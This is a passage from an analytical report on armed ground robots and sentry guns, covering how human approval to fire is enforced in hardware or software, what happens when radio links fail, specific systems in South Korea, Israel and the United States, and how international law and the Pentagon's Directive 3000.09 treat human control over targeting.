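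The arming signal passes through a hardware barrier. The operator closes a physical switch, and dedicated circuits at both ends carry its state to the gun, separately from the targeting software. A bug in that software could produce a trigger signal at the wrong moment, but the gun would still lack the arming signal. If the software labels a farmer as a fighter and the operator agrees, however, the gun receives all three signals. The patent's statement that the extra barriers ensure "that unintended firing will not happen" is therefore too strong.

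The design also gives the operator rather little to see. The request for approval may consist of still images, the software's classification of the threat and a map showing the positions of the target and friendly troops. It travels over a highly reliable radio link with limited bandwidth, which probably explains the use of still images. A second radio with more capacity can carry what the operator needs for manual control, but approval doesn't depend on it. An operator could therefore satisfy every safeguard in the patent without live visual confirmation of a moving person.

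The third design uses the same robot without the physical switch. The operator still gets a request and taps "approve", but the tap only changes a value in a program, and the robot waits for it because a setting requires it to. This design is the easiest to convert to autonomous firing because the software already does everything else, so the change requires no new parts or capabilities. One update could convert a whole fleet without changing how the robots look. A brochure could truthfully describe any of the three designs as having a "human in the loop".

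### What a physical barrier adds

When a physical barrier stops a robot from firing without human approval, removing that check means opening each robot and changing its hardware. This takes time, leaves evidence for an inspector to find and would normally call for a new safety review. The barrier also prevents a programming error or a hasty order from removing the check by itself.

A weapon whose controls require human approval can still be converted to fire by itself. Testa told Lopez in 2014 that the Army could "easily" enable its existing remote weapon stations, which soldiers aimed and fired by hand, to aim and engage by themselves. He said that Army doctrine stood in the way, and that the sensors and processors of the time would have offered "little or no assurance" about what the gun was shooting at. Dean wrote at about the same time that automatic engagement "is not desired currently",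 but did not describe it as technically out of reach.

A switch also can't show which target the operator had in mind when closing it. In the 2024 patent, software uses the time limit and the unbroken track to match the approval to the target. If a unit routinely armed the weapon at the start of a patrol and left it armed, the barrier would still protect against some faults, but it would no longer represent a decision about a particular person. To determine how much control humans had over a robot, an inspector would need to see both the wiring and the unit's operating procedures.

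### When the link fails

All of these designs depend on a radio link, which ground robots often lose. Shay points out that concrete, stone and steel weaken the signals so much that in a city the operator has to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot. In Iraq, American troops also carried thousands of jammers to block radio-controlled bombs. Strange Horizons cites 2007 tests for the US Department of Homeland Security in which radio interference had "serious-to-catastrophic" effects on ten of fourteen robots.

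A late command can be worse than a lost one. Early versions of SWORDS sometimes took as long as eight seconds to respond, enough time for a person to walk 12 metres. Before the robots went to Iraq, engineers changed them to ignore any command that didn't arrive promptly.

If the link fails completely, the robot has to follow a rule its designers chose in advance. They have four main options, some of which they can combine.

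| Response to link loss | Reason to choose it | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Nobody can see the target or call off the shot | Troops who rely on the gun lose its cover, and an enemy can silence it by jamming |
| Stop moving | The robot can't run into anyone | It sits in the open, where the enemy may destroy or capture it |
| Return to base or to the last place with a signal | The unit may get back both the robot and the link | A robot with a loaded gun drives among people with no one watching |
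| Finish an engagement already approved | A short dropout doesn't interrupt the shot | The operator can't cancel if the target surrenders or a child appears |

Morin and colleagues combine the first two. Losing the main link makes the gun safe, and losing the second also cuts the robot's power. Testa's similar rule for Army weapon stations was that when the link drops, the weapon stops what it is doing and starts nothing new. The system in the 2024 patent likewise puts the weapon in a safe state if any of its three signal channels develops a severe fault.

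It is hard to decide when a link counts as lost and the robot should hold fire, because radio links often drop messages. If one missing message disarms the gun, it will keep cutting out during a fight, and Testa warned that a soldier defending himself "can't afford dropped messages to the point that the weapon often stops shooting". If the robot waits a full second before reacting, it can fire ten more rounds that nobody can stop. Testa's team was aiming for a video delay of no more than a quarter of a second, which is still long enough for two or three rounds.

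A 2018 US safety briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association lists an unsafe return to base among the standard hazards of uncrewed systems. The robot's own infantry may have moved onto a path that was clear on the way out. Making the gun safe before the robot starts back removes the worst danger, but leaves the robot unable to defend itself on the way.

Letting the robot finish an approved engagement after losing contact is the option closest to autonomous firing, and its risk depends on what counts as finishing. Completing a two-second burst at a parked truck adds little risk. Following a man through a wood for a minute and shooting when he comes into view is riskier, because the software has to decide that he is still the same man, and the operator's last view of him is a minute old. US policy bars a semi-autonomous robot from choosing new targets after it loses contact,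 but does not bar it from engaging one that the operator has already selected. A designer who allows this could make the approval expire quickly and require an unbroken track of the target. The 2024 patent applies both checks to approvals even while the link is working.

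## Which armed robots could fire without approval, and why is the function held back?

One manufacturer, DODAAM of South Korea, has openly described a gun with a setting that lets it fire without approval. The evidence for other weapons is thinner and includes one sentence by a trade journalist about an Israeli robot, press reports from 2007 about guns on the Gaza border, and an American general's remark that firing without a person was feasible. In the table, "approves" refers to what the army or manufacturer has said about normal use.

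| Weapon | Can it fire without approval? | Who approves fire |
|---|---|---|
| Super aEgis II, South Korea | Yes, in two of its three modes | An operator, who enters a password and then fires |
| SGR-A1, South Korea, now retired | Apparently not | An operator working with a commander |
| Sentry Tech, Israel | No evidence that it can, but this was a long-term aim in 2007 | A soldier in a command centre |
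| Jaguar, Israel | Yes, according to one trade journalist | A person in the control room |
| Origin, United States, 2020 trial | Feasible, according to the general in charge | A person looking at the sensor image |
| Fort Knox vehicles, United States, 2026 test | Unknown | An operator who reviews what the vehicles find |

### South Korea's sentry guns

The nearest forerunners of armed ground robots are sentry guns, turrets that watch an area for people and aim at them. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Swedish peace research institute, found only three models and named Israel and South Korea as the only producers, though China or Russia could have had a sentry gun without advertising it.

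DODAAM finished the Super aEgis II in 2010. It normally carries a 12.7 mm machine gun, and can supposedly detect and lock on to a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km at night. DODAAM originally designed it to do everything by itself, including questioning and warning the person through a speech system and then firing. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave it three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the firing command by hand. In the second, the gun acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time.

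According to DODAAM, all its users had chosen the mode with the password. SIPRI took this account from a BBC article of July 2015. The account of the buyers' worries is fairly credible, because a company gains little by admitting that customers didn't trust its gun. The claim about the users' settings is weaker, because DODAAM may not know what buyers do with the gun after delivery, and the reported buyers, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, use it to guard air bases and other sensitive sites.

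Army Guide's product listing, *Super aEgis II Robot*, also includes "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among the gun's features. The owner can choose a mode that needs no operator's permission, but owners reportedly use one in which the gun stays locked until somebody enters the password. Popular Science called the gun's request for permission "more a courtesy than a requirement", which fits the design but not its reported use.

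DODAAM also sells a version on an unmanned ground vehicle, the Athena, which would make it an armed ground robot in the full sense. SIPRI mentions an allegation that the South Korean army used the Athena in combat in Iraq, but notes that very little public information about it exists. One of the two articles SIPRI cites dates from 2005, five years before DODAAM finished the Super aEgis II, so the allegation may well concern a different machine.

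The other South Korean gun, Samsung's SGR-A1, dates from 2006. It reportedly could only alert an operator, who then took control, spoke to the person through the gun's audio equipment and decided whether to fire. Each gun needed at least an operator and a commander. The SGR-A1 could also reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. This would have helped an operator, but a designer would also want it in a gun meant to fire by itself.

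Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* repeated a 2007 news report that South Korea was deploying the SGR-A1 along its border with the North. According to SIPRI, the army never put these guns inside the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between the two countries, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. The army tried them in Afghanistan and Iraq instead, and had retired them by 2017.

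### Sentry Tech and the words "for now"

In 2007 the Israeli army was installing remote-controlled guns called Sentry Tech, made by the Israeli company Rafael, along its 60 km border with Gaza. *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?* (Shachtman, 2009) describes guns in armoured pillboxes a few hundred metres apart, connected by fibre-optic cables to a command centre. When a ground sensor or drone detected something, the operator could turn a gun towards it, examine it through the gun's day and night cameras, and fire at a range of up to nearly 1,500 metres. One centre could control up to 15 guns.

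JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) first describes sensors that "would shoot anything" entering the border strip. A few lines later, it says an operator can authorise the destruction of whatever the sensors detect. Opall-Rome's *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (2007) also says that somebody verifies and authorises the target before the operator pushes a button to fire. Her reporting for Defense News, an American trade paper, seems to be the source of most of the other accounts.

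The long-term aim was a "closed-loop" system that needed no human intervention. Defense Industry Daily wrote that the guns required a human to activate and fire them "for now". Before this changed, according to Opall-Rome, as quoted by Shachtman, commanders had to be completely satisfied with the sensor network, and the 19- and 20-year-old soldiers at the screens had to be thoroughly trained. Until then, a commanding officer would have to approve the shot before a soldier pressed the button.

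Read literally, these conditions govern when the *officer's* approval could lapse, and the young soldier would still press the button. It would make little sense to train those soldiers as a step towards removing them. The reports therefore describe two possible changes, from two people to one and from one person to none, but give conditions only for the first.

Soldiers apparently kept the decision to fire for at least the next decade. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes observers activating the guns from a command centre. Human Rights Watch, quoted by The World (2016), said soldiers evaluated the data and decided whether to fire, and SIPRI gave a similar description in 2017. Commanders may never have trusted the sensors enough to remove the operator. They may also have seen little reason to try, since one soldier could already cover many guns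 from a safe room.

The closed loop also had a tactical weakness. Haninah Levine, a critic whom Shachtman quotes, expected Palestinians to send unarmed civilians towards the fence to teach the army to ignore the alarms, and argued that soldiers would need to judge each case. This tactic would waste the army's time if an operator controlled the gun, but an automatic gun would shoot the civilians.

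### Jaguar

Israel's Jaguar, which patrols the same border, is a six-wheeled robot of about 1.5 tonnes with a 7.62 mm machine gun. It can drive itself to a chosen point and steer around obstacles. The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* (2021) reports that it was supposed to take over routine patrols and free up a battalion.

The operator normally approves targets on a "touch and fire" screen. The weapon station's cameras can detect a person at up to 1.2 km by day and 800 metres at night. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Droid TW, the operator could recognise what kind of person it was only within about 300 metres by day and 200 metres at night, unless the camera can zoom in further.

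The army's clearest statement about who handles threats comes from a soldier in one of its videos, who says that when there is a threat, "there is always a person in the control room ...". His words fit a rule that a person approves every shot, but they could also describe a person supervising a gun that fires by itself. The written announcement, IDF's *‘Jaguar’* (2021), says that observers and commanders have "full operational control", but the sentence is about how the robot drives, so the phrase may not cover firing.

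The contrary claim comes from Arie Egozi, a journalist who covered the Jaguar for Shephard Media, a defence trade publisher. The National Interest quotes him as writing that "where necessary, pre-programmed scenarios enable the UGV [unmanned ground vehicle] to fire autonomously". The quotation appears to come from Shephard's *Jaguar prowls into action*, in which an army spokesperson confirmed that the robot was in use on the Gaza border and was quoted on future sensors and weapons. As quoted in The National Interest, the sentence about autonomous fire cites no official or document and does not describe the scenarios.

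That October, StrategyPage's *Armor* (2021) made a similar claim about both the Jaguar and another Israeli robot, the Rex Mk II. It cites no sources, and its wording is close enough to Egozi's that it may just repeat his claim. The evidence that the Jaguar has an autonomous firing function therefore comes mostly from one journalist.

He may still be right. The function would be easy to add to a touch-and-fire robot. The scenarios might also be narrower than they sound. The Jaguar's weapon station can track and shoot down small drones, and a pre-programmed response to a drone would be far less controversial than a pre-programmed response to a person at the fence. The National Interest suggests the function could also keep the robot fighting when its command link fails. SWORDS would have held fire in that situation.

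The soldier's statement and Egozi's can both be true, since one concerns permission and the other capability. Later reporting doesn't settle the matter. D'Cruze (2023) wrote *Meet 'Jaguar', Israel's advanced military robot that can replace humans* five days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, but mainly repeated the army's description from 2021. No detailed account of the Jaguar in the war that followed seems to be public, so nobody outside the army can say whether it has fired, or in which mode.

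### American tests, from Yuma to Fort Knox

In 2020 the US Army tested two experimental robots named Origin in the Arizona desert during the Project Convergence exercise. The robots took turns advancing, and each carried a small drone on a cable to look over the next ridge. One robot entered a mock town, spotted "enemy" forces and opened fire after a person approved. Its software then identified a T-72 tank beyond its gun's range, and the robot sent the tank's position to the artillery, again with a person's approval.

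Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, said in an interview at the time that a person always looked at the sensor image before deciding to engage. He thought the robot could technically have done this without a person, but said the Army would not allow it because it was an "ethics-based organization". He added, "There will be a human in the loop." Coffman also ran the Army's programme for armed robots, so his account is unusually good evidence of what the Army intended in 2020. It is weaker evidence about the technology, because he gave no error rates and described the software's vision as "nascent".

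Another part of Coffman's plan is hard to reconcile with his promise. To avoid overloading the radio network, he wanted robots to identify targets themselves and send back only a tweet-length message giving the type, number and position of the vehicles. A person can't visually confirm a target from text, so the robot would also have to send an image before each shot. That would use the bandwidth the short messages were supposed to save, at a time when the enemy may be jamming the link.

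The Army was also far from solving identification. Its analysts had labelled more than 3.5 million images by hand to teach the software to recognise vehicles, but they still needed it to tell an ordinary pickup truck from one with a machine gun in the back.

The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle might have brought this work into ordinary units, but it never reached them. The Army originally planned three sizes, up to 30 tons, to serve as scouts and escorts for crewed vehicles. Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) says the Army hoped that one operator might eventually control several of them, or that they might work more autonomously. Driving proved a serious obstacle, and after a software test in June 2024 an official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy".

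The programme ended the following spring for reasons that had little to do with the gun. Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reported an internal email in which Major General Glenn Dean wrote that development would stop. An Army source said the service didn't want to depend on a single company and pay almost $3 million per vehicle. By August 2025 the Army had in mind a successor capped at $650,000 per vehicle, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

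The Pentagon now wants ground robots mostly for work other than firing weapons. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) lists the missions for a demonstration planned for October 2026, including reconnaissance, transport, bomb disposal and casualty evacuation. The list has no attack mission, and force protection and perimeter security come closest to a sentry gun's job. *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026) reports that many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys.

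*Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes a test at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, in which four vehicles searched for targets without human drivers. One used satellite images to guide itself up a hill and stopped halfway when it spotted a possible target. Two others moved forward to support it, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards away. An operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone at it.

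The vehicles came from RACER, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to get robots across rough country without a driver. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) described the programme as close to completion in January. The test is therefore much better evidence about autonomous movement than about autonomous fire. Campbell and Slayton don't specify whether the operator reviewed live video, still images or labels on a map, so it is unclear whether this counted as visual confirmation.

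A photograph from the test shows one operator supervising all four vehicles. In the 2018 Wingman trial, five people ran a single vehicle. Demonstrations usually have plenty of engineers standing by, so these figures aren't a fair measure of how many soldiers a unit would need. But an operator supervising several vehicles will be under pressure when they find targets at the same time, because one person has to confirm the targets in turn, and either the last vehicle waits or the operator hurries.

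American companies also sell guns that aim themselves. Allen Control Systems makes Bullfrog, a turret that shoots at small drones, and says that an operator must order it to fire. As with DODAAM, this is a company's description of its own product, and it does not specify whether a physical barrier or only a software setting enforces the requirement.

### Reasons for keeping a person at the trigger

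Armies already let some weapons fire without approval. SIPRI counted 17 models of active protection system, which shoot down missiles and rockets just before they hit a vehicle. All 17 are designed to work without human approval because there is no time to ask for it. A system that takes 0.3 seconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away. At least 89 countries have automatic air defence weapons.

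These weapons aim at objects that computers can recognise by their speed and path. Few civilian objects move like an incoming rocket, but a fighter walking towards a fence moves much like anybody else. The ship version of the American Phalanx gun can fire at fast attack boats as well as airborne targets, while the land version engages only airborne ones. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. When Israel's Trophy protection system is on an unmanned vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator.

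Fear of error is the most common reason for holding back automatic fire at people. It explains the safeguards on the Super aEgis II and the Israeli commanders' caution about their sensors, and Robert Testa gave the same reason in 2014 for not automating the US Army's weapon stations. In principle, this reason would no longer apply if the machines became accurate enough. The sentry guns in SIPRI's survey were far from accurate enough, because they recognised people mainly by heat and movement and couldn't tell soldiers from civilians. DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform, which would help against a uniformed army but very little against fighters in ordinary clothes.

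Better software may not remove the problem as quickly as test scores suggest, because the enemy adapts. Once people know what makes a gun fire, they can avoid it, imitate it, or, as Levine predicted in Gaza, send someone harmless to set it off. An army would need to keep gathering evidence that its software works against opponents who are trying to fool it.

Customer demand is a weak reason by itself for holding the function back. DODAAM's buyers wanted safeguards because they feared mistakes, so their demand would probably weaken if they became less afraid. Demand could also change faster than the technology. The company kept the automatic modes when it added the password, so an owner who wanted to use them would not have to wait for a new gun.

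Lawyers disagree about whether a sentry gun can lawfully operate in fully automatic mode. Some argue that this is necessarily unlawful because the gun can't tell civilians from soldiers or weigh the harm to bystanders against the military gain. Machines that did these tasks better would weaken that argument. Others argue that the mode could already be lawful where nobody expects civilians, such as in the Demilitarized Zone. For them, the setting matters more than the software, so a gun that was lawful in an empty strip of land could become unlawful when a farmer started working there.

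Critics raise public acceptance more than armies and manufacturers do in their explanations. Human Rights Watch argues that human control is essential for keeping civilian casualties low, and Popular Science mentions an open letter against autonomous weapons with 20,000 signatures. The National Interest expected the Jaguar to attract continued scrutiny, partly because the army might use it against protesters. Public opinion doesn't follow technical progress closely. Opposition could grow after a well-publicised accident even if the guns had become more accurate on average, or weaken during a desperate war while they were still inaccurate.

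Coffman's appeal to ethics can be read in two ways. If he meant that a machine should never decide to kill a person, his objection would apply even to a gun that made no mistakes. If he meant only that the Army shouldn't use software that might kill the wrong people, his reason is again fear of error, and it would no longer apply once the software became reliable enough.

Other Army officials have left more room for change. William Nelson, then a deputy at Army Futures Command, told Warrior Maven that the United States had a "value-based military" and would keep it. He also said the Army would experiment to find out which levels of autonomy were "needed and are acceptable" on future battlefields. Experiments can't show whether a person ought to choose the target, though they can measure how often a gun picks the wrong one.

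## Do law and policy require a person to confirm each target?

Neither the main treaty on the conduct of war nor published American policy expressly requires a person to look at each target before an armed robot fires. The law requires attackers to check what they are shooting at, which is hard to do without somebody looking when the target is a person. National policies add requirements. The American policy is the most detailed one published, and it allows more automatic fire than officials imply when they promise a "human in the loop".

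### The duty to verify

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine, Russia, Britain and South Korea have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but both accept its central principle, distinction, as binding on every army. Under that principle, attackers may aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and other military targets.

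Article 57 also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

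These articles specify who must verify a target but not how, so they don't require a human to look at every target, though some people read them that way. Armed forces have long used other methods of verification. An artillery crew fires at coordinates sent by an observer, and a ship's crew fires at a radar track. If the person who fires always had to see the target, most artillery fire would be illegal, and governments don't consider it so.

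The "feasible" standard requires more of a robot's operator than of a gun crew ten kilometres away, because the operator already has a camera beside the gun. If the link works and the robot isn't in immediate danger, looking takes a few seconds and may show that the target is holding a shovel or is a child. It would be very hard to argue that such a check wasn't feasible. A distant gun crew may have to rely on somebody else's report, but an operator who could have looked at the screen has little excuse for doing so.

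Jamming can prevent an operator from visually confirming a target, but the robot still may not fire at whatever it finds. If nobody can verify a person's status by other means, the person counts as a civilian. A commander who expected the jamming might also have to justify choosing a weapon that he could neither check nor recall.

The best argument against requiring a separate check for each target is that one "attack" may include many bursts of fire. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but doesn't specify whether one attack is a single burst or a whole afternoon's shooting. If a robot's entire mission is one attack, a commander could verify beforehand that a trench holds only enemy soldiers, and the robot could then fire many times on the basis of that check. If every burst is an attack, somebody or something has to verify every target. Lawyers haven't settled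 which reading is correct. The broader one is reasonable for a row of parked tanks but works badly for people, because a person can gain the law's protection between one burst and the next.

### Surrender and injury

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who is too badly wounded or sick to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. It applies when the attacker recognises that the person is out of the fight, or should have recognised it in the circumstances.

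A check made in advance can't satisfy this duty. A commander may establish at dawn that everyone in a trench is an enemy soldier, but he can't know which of them will have surrendered by noon.

What an attacker "ought to have recognised" is less clear when the attacker is a machine. Suppose a soldier raises his hands in front of a robot that is firing by itself and senses only heat and movement. The army could argue that the robot could not recognise the surrender. A court might well answer that the people who sent the robot knew this, and that an army can't reduce its duties by choosing a weapon with poor sensors. On that view, a robot could lawfully fire at people without a human check only if it detected surrender and injury about as well as an attentive soldier watching the same scene. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun could reportedly recognise raised arms, but that would not help it identify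 an unconscious man.

These rules are therefore a much stronger legal reason to keep an operator watching when the target is a person than when it is a machine, because a drone with nobody aboard can't surrender or be wounded. The operator may still have to check that the drone is an enemy one and that nobody is standing behind it.

### Weapon reviews

Article 36 requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers do this before the weapon enters service, so their review can't replace checking targets in the field, and Article 36 doesn't require anyone to look at those targets.

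A review can still influence how much the operator has to check. Reviewers might approve a sentry gun's automatic mode for a closed minefield but reject it for a village road. They might also approve a robot only on the understanding that an operator confirms each target. If a later software update removed that step, the original approval would no longer apply, and the state would need to review the weapon again.

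The treaty doesn't require governments to publish these reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the lawyers examined a dormant automatic mode or only the mode the army said it would use.

### The Red Cross and the United States

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, thinks the existing rules are too weak for autonomous weapons. In 2021 it asked governments to adopt a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on any whose effects users can't adequately predict. It would allow others if their targets, area and duration of use were limited, they were used mainly where there are no civilians, and a person could intervene. It objects on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software, and on legal grounds because such weapons endanger civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight.

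The Red Cross proposal would require a person to select every human target. This is close to requiring visual confirmation, although an operator could in principle select someone from a still image or another soldier's report.

The United States rejects any fixed level of human involvement. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, it said the standard is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. There is a good case for this flexibility, because requiring human approval of every shot would disable a system that has a fraction of a second to stop a missile. A fixed rule can also be too lenient, since a hurried tap on an "approve" button might satisfy it.

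The flexibility makes it hard to prove that anyone has broken the standard. In a joint review of the American policy, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic object that it doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. That objection matters less for missile defence, where a test can show whether the system hits missiles and spares aircraft. For a robot with a machine gun pointed at a treeline, "appropriate" could mean anything from a careful look at each person to a commander's decision that morning to send the robot out.

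Someone who accepts the flexible standard can still conclude that ground robots need a person to confirm every shot. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where a sensor has little to confuse with the target. He led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and once authorised fire that wounded two of his own men. In close combat on the ground, he argues, soldiers have to infer intent. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos believes that more data and computing power won't solve this. His examples can't support a claim that strong, but they do show why success in the air would be poor evidence that automatic fire would work in a street.

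### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in January 2023 to replace the original 2012 version. Its central requirement is that weapons must let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the glossary doesn't define.

The requirement applies to the weapon's design, which must allow human judgment. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers may fire. Because the directive refers to "commanders and operators", an officer who never sees the target may make some of the judgment.

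The design rules also require a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and area that match its users' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from the operator. Testers must try it against enemies who use realistic countermeasures. The controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", with clear feedback on the system's status and clear ways to switch functions on and off.

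None of these rules mentions live video, a minimum image quality or how long the operator must watch. Target selection means "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", and a person could do that from a map symbol. The operator of a semi-autonomous robot must choose its targets, but the directive leaves what the operator must see first to commanders, training and rules of engagement. Armies keep many rules of engagement secret and can change them far more easily than a treaty.

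### Which robots need senior approval

A weapon that can select its own targets normally needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development, and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review it both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

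The review requirement covers weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". An American version of South Korea's Super aEgis II would therefore need approval even if every unit used only the mode that requires a password. Converting an existing remote-controlled gun into an autonomous one also requires a review, whether engineers change its wiring or its software.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review. The first is a semi-autonomous weapon with no mode meant for autonomous use. The second is an autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel (equipment). The third is an operator-supervised weapon that defends occupied bases, vehicles or ships against materiel targets when attacks are too fast or too numerous for normal human control. The fourth is an operator-supervised weapon that defends deployed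 uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets. The table applies these rules to some possible ground robots.

| Robot's intended use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fires a machine gun only at targets the operator selects | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Also has a mode for selecting and shooting people, which its unit leaves off | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| Automatically shoots drones that attack it, while an operator can stop it | No | It defends an uncrewed vehicle against materiel |
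| Automatically shoots soldiers who approach it | Yes | People are not materiel |
| Automatically shoots drones that attack infantry on foot | Apparently yes | The exemptions list bases, vehicles and ships, but not troops in the open |
| Automatically jams an approaching drone | No | Jamming is non-lethal and non-kinetic |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new in the 2023 text, and it matters most for ground robots. Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles, it isn't limited to fast or massed attacks. It is also unclear whether it covers equipment with people inside. An army lawyer could argue that an approaching enemy truck is a materiel target, so a supervised robot may select and engage it in self-defence, while another could reply that shooting at a truck also means shooting at its driver. The software would also have to tell an armed pickup from an ordinary one,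 which the US Army was still training its software to do in 2020.

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general rules on design, testing and legal review. Field commanders need senior approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. For example, a captain who found an unapproved automatic mode in his robot's menu could not lawfully activate it on his own authority.

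The word "intended" may leave a gap. If only a software setting makes a robot wait for its operator, its owners could still describe it as semi-autonomous because they intend to use it only with that setting on. The directive requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt, but doesn't require them to publish those reasons.

Experiments also get more freedom, because "fielding" means operational use and excludes tests and exercises. Before a project reaches formal development, engineers could let a robot choose and shoot at dummy targets on a range without asking the three officials.

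### Waivers and secrecy

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a similar waiver, but the three reviewing officials had to request it together, whereas now any one of several officials can ask. The 2012 waiver also expressly left the legal review in place. The current waiver has no such exception, but the armed services must still carry out legal reviews under a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover.

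It is hard to know how the process works in practice. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. That may be because nobody had proposed one that needed it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had gone through it since.

Human Rights Watch also argues that the 2023 revision weakened the policy. It correctly notes that the revision replaced a promise to "ensure" that weapons will work as expected with one of "sufficient confidence". The newer phrase may be more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a robot will behave in combat. The organisation also warns that the new definition of "unintended engagement" might leave out accidental harm to things nearby, but this is mostly mistaken because the full definition includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage".

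Its more basic objection is that the directive regulates autonomous weapons that target people instead of banning them. The directive does allow a robot that selects and shoots soldiers by itself, provided it has senior approval, and in an emergency the robot could go into service without that approval.

### What happens when the link fails

The American directive of 2012 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected.

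The 2023 text doesn't contain this sentence. Human Rights Watch compares the two versions in some detail but does not mention the deletion.

By definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not the link is working. A robot designed to start choosing targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior review. If a robot did so by accident, that would be a failure. The glossary lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, and designers have to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failure.

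The deletion matters in practice because the old sentence gave engineers and inspectors a specific test. They could cut the link and see whether the robot looked for new targets. Under the current text, they have to derive that test from a definition. Neither version completely banned robots from fighting on alone, since the old directive also allowed senior officials to approve weapons outside its standard rules.

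Both versions let the robot finish an engagement against a target that the operator selected before the link failed. Both also require the engagement to stay within the time its users intended, and the current version also limits the area. An army could satisfy the time requirement with a limit of two seconds or, for a slower mission, twenty minutes.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update of the directive was part of the president's wider push for the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon has apparently not published a new text. It may have missed the deadline or finished a version that it hasn't released.

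The rewrite could affect ground robots even if its wording on guns stays the same. Just Security points out that the directive concentrates on individual weapons, while AI increasingly helps commanders with the steps before a weapon fires. Suppose software in a headquarters proposes forty targets, an officer approves the list, and a robot engages them. The robot could still count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets, even if the officer saw only names and map positions.

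American targeting doctrine may already be moving in this direction. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. This doesn't show that officers have stopped checking targets, but a rule about who selects the target will matter less if that person mostly accepts what software proposes.

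The effect of these rules also depends on whether people follow them. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. Officials said that Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects the watchdog surveyed included target recognition and seeing through camouflage, both of which could influence what a robot's operator sees. The directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's AI principles, so such lapses could undermine the reviews even if the wording stays the same.

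### What Congress has proposed

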